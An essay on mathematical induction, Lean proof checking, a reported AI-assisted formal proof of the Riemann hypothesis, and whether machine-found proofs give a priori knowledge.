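A proof can show that 7 + 5 must be 12. It can also establish something about every number at once, which no list of correct sums can do. Language models now help to prove theorems that nobody had proved before. This is a new way to test generality, and whether a system can justify a general truth without counting cases.

### How six lines cover every number

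Two rules define addition for the whole numbers from 0 upwards. S(n) stands for the number after n.

(1) n + 0 = n

(2) n + S(m) = S(n + m)

Rule 2 is the bracket rule that Frege found missing from Leibniz's proof, in different notation. Neither rule directly gives 0 + n = n, because the 0 in rule 1 is on the right. The proof goes as follows:

1. 0 + 0 = 0, by rule 1.
2. Suppose that 0 + k = k for some number k.
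3. Then 0 + S(k) = S(0 + k), by rule 2.
4. S(0 + k) = S(k), by the supposition in line 2.
5. So if the statement is true of k, it is also true of the next number, S(k).
6. It is true of 0, and its truth carries over from each number to the next, so it is true of every number.

Starting from line 1 and applying line 5 three times gives 0 + 3 = 3. Reaching 0 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 this way would take a million applications, but nobody has to carry them out, because line 5 works for any k and repeatedly adding 1 to 0 reaches every whole number. Mathematicians call this method mathematical induction, but it is not the kind of induction that Hume doubted and Mill relied on.

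A computer could check the first million cases of 0 + n = n almost instantly, but that would not prove the statement for n = 1,000,001. Patterns in arithmetic sometimes fail. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

### What Lean checks

A formal proof includes every step, even those that proofs written for people usually leave for an expert to fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer. The program most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that can be used in further proofs.

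Lean checks proofs with a small part of its code called the kernel. For the proof above, the kernel confirms that each line follows from the definition of addition, a rule of logic or something it has already checked. The result doesn't depend on how often anyone has written the statement.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version does not exclude 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it will pass the kernel, however closely the statement resembles a very well-known theorem. The example also shows that people still have to make sure a formal statement means what they think it means.

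### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the endless sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which they picture as points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on one vertical line, where the real part of s is 1/2. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

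On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes it as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean. The proof also covers a family of related functions.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described and experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly that statement. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, as did several other checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set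 theory, never to accept a false proof.

In a separate check, Rubinstein found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it relies on no extra assumptions. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed all of Rubinstein's checks the following day. A person reading one line a minute for eight hours a day would need about 97 years to read the original and just over five months to read the shorter version.

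Claude had a good deal of human guidance in finding the proof. In an account quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he decided to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, then steered the work towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. He says Claude then supplied many of the surprising steps and "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because it took months of direction from an exceptionally talented mathematician. Nobody has tested that by running Claude without the guidance, but Alpöge's account supports crediting a person, a network and a proof checker working together.

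### What repetition cannot explain

Mathematicians had calculated trillions of zeros without finding an exception, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that they had widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. A model that only matched text written before November 2026 could therefore have answered that the hypothesis was probably true. It could not have copied a proof, because nobody had one. As late as August, Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had been working on a separate 940-page draft without AI, but said it was far from ready.

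So a system built around a network can establish a general truth whose proof was not in any training text, and repetition of the answer cannot explain how. By contrast, an Anthropic model produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, but *FLT* (2026), another post on Xena, points out that it followed an exposition published in 1995. The model had to fill in an enormous number of steps, but people had already written down the overall argument.

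The Riemann proof still relied partly on published results, and Rubinstein's page links to a guide that lists them. Models may well be better at using techniques that appear often in text, and this success does not rule that out.

The checker alone does not account for the success either. Lean rejects invalid steps, but it does not indicate which valid steps lead towards the goal. If every line of the short version had offered just two valid choices, there would have been 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to search blindly. Something had to pick out promising steps, and according to Alpöge, Claude did much of this. This ability is distinct from reliable calculation, since models that can prove general theorems may still make mistakes when they add long numbers without tools.

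It is Lean's kernel, however, that guarantees the proof is correct. The kernel would accept the same files from a person, a network or a random process, so its acceptance is no evidence that Claude represents the theorem as necessary. Claude might have become good at producing steps that Lean accepts while still treating the theorem the same way as a well-supported fact. Rubinstein and others checked the Lean files, not Claude's hidden states.

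### Whether a computer's output can be a priori knowledge

Duede and Davey ask when a computer's output can give people a priori knowledge, which Kant thought did not depend on experience for its justification. Their main example is the four colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took over a month. No person could check them all by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that believing the theorem therefore required the premise that carefully written programs are reliable, which made it empirical knowledge.

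Duede and Davey side with Tyler Burge, who disagreed. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember having proved a preliminary result that morning. The mathematician relies on memory, but the justification for the result comes from the remembered reasoning, not from a premise about the reliability of memory. Appel and Haken's program likewise carried out reasoning that they understood at every step. On Burge's view, they were entitled to accept its output unless they had reason to think the computer had malfunctioned.

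A trained network is different because nobody knows what procedure it follows. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has never misjudged whether a map can be coloured, and that then approves all 1,834 cases. Its record would give strong inductive grounds for the theorem but not, in their view, mathematical knowledge. If a network instead writes out a formal proof, people can verify it with a checker they do understand, such as Lean. The check lets them know a priori that the theorem is true, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

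Tymoczko's side can draw a good reply from recent experience with Lean. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. On Burge's view, people may trust a device only while they have no reason to doubt it, and these bugs gave them a reason to doubt the checkers. The Lean community responded by running several independent checkers, hoping that they would not share a bug. Scientists reason in the same way when they repeat a measurement with different instruments.

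Duede and Davey can answer that such tests only establish that the machine is carrying out the reasoning, which is still what justifies the theorem. Checkers with their own correctness proofs help their case, since those proofs replace a track record with an argument. But people still have to trust that a physical computer ran the checker properly, so their confidence in the Riemann hypothesis seems to be at least partly empirical. That does not make the hypothesis contingent, just as learning from a computer that a large number is prime, in Kripke's example, does not make its primality contingent.

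### Whether proofs from language models can justify anything

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that proofs generated by language models cannot give proper mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. Part of their case adapts Kripke's puzzle about quus. A model learns from finitely many examples, so it may have picked up a concept that differs from the usual one in some untested case. For instance, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it gives 5. People also learn from finitely many examples, but they share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that such deviations are rare among them. A model's good record is therefore only probabilistic evidence that its next proof is correct, like a test that can make it almost certain that a number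 is prime without proving it.

Tanswell and Berg doubt that having people check the proofs is enough, because people are bad at watching for rare errors, and a model's errors can turn up anywhere, in prose that sounds authoritative. Better models make checking harder because their errors are rarer. Tanswell and Berg also find it inadequate to have a model translate its written proof into Lean, because the translation is then the least reliable step. Lean might accept a proof of something trivial, or of a theorem slightly different from the one in the written version.

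The computer scientist Talia Ringer argues that a model's unreliability does not matter if it writes a formal proof of a theorem that people have already stated, because the kernel checks the proof. The Riemann proof now illustrates this. Alpöge released no written paper to translate from, and the statement had been in Mathlib since before the proof existed. If Claude had a deviant concept of addition, any step that relied on it would still have had to agree with Mathlib's definition, and 2 + 2 = 5 would fail on line 1,389 as it would anywhere else. People need to check only the statement and the definitions it uses.

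This reply is convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, but it does not cover every formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and Buzzard reports that in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Another company, Axiom, produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. In such cases, Tanswell and Berg's worry about translation still applies, but to the statement rather than the proof.

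They also hold that proofs should provide understanding, and the Riemann proof supports them on this point. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The 265-page guide on Rubinstein's page, written with the help of AI models, derives the hypothesis from one central inequality, but in the guide that inequality still depends on thirteen unproved assumptions. Leibniz wanted reason to show why a truth must hold, and he might have said that people have a proof of the theorem but do not yet know why it must be true.

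### From axioms to necessity

A formal proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain axioms and definitions. Suppose that someone keeps rule 2 but replaces rule 1 with

n + 0 = S(n)

Then 7 + 0 is 8, 7 + 1 is 9, and so on up to 7 + 5 = 13. The earlier proof, with its first line changed to match, now shows that 0 + n = S(n) for every n. If someone defined "+" this way in Lean, the kernel would correctly accept all of this, because "+" would stand for a function that adds two numbers and then adds 1. Lean cannot check whether a definition matches what people mean by "plus".

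A valid proof guarantees that the theorem is true in every possible world where the axioms are true, so if the axioms are necessary, the theorem is too. It is easy to accept that rules 1 and 2 are necessary, since they define addition. This is less obvious for Lean's standard axioms, which include a version of the axiom of choice, a principle about infinite collections that some mathematicians have rejected.

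A model can therefore be very good at deriving consequences from axioms without representing the axioms or their consequences as necessarily true. But a model that can prove things could use that ability to reject a false sum repeated in its training data. Researchers could test whether it does by training it to accept a false sum of two large numbers, as Slocum and colleagues did with other false claims, and then asking it to prove the sum in Lean with the usual definition of addition. Every attempt would fail, and the model could also prove the correct sum. The model might then abandon the false sum, or it might keep asserting it and attribute the failed proofs to an error in Lean.
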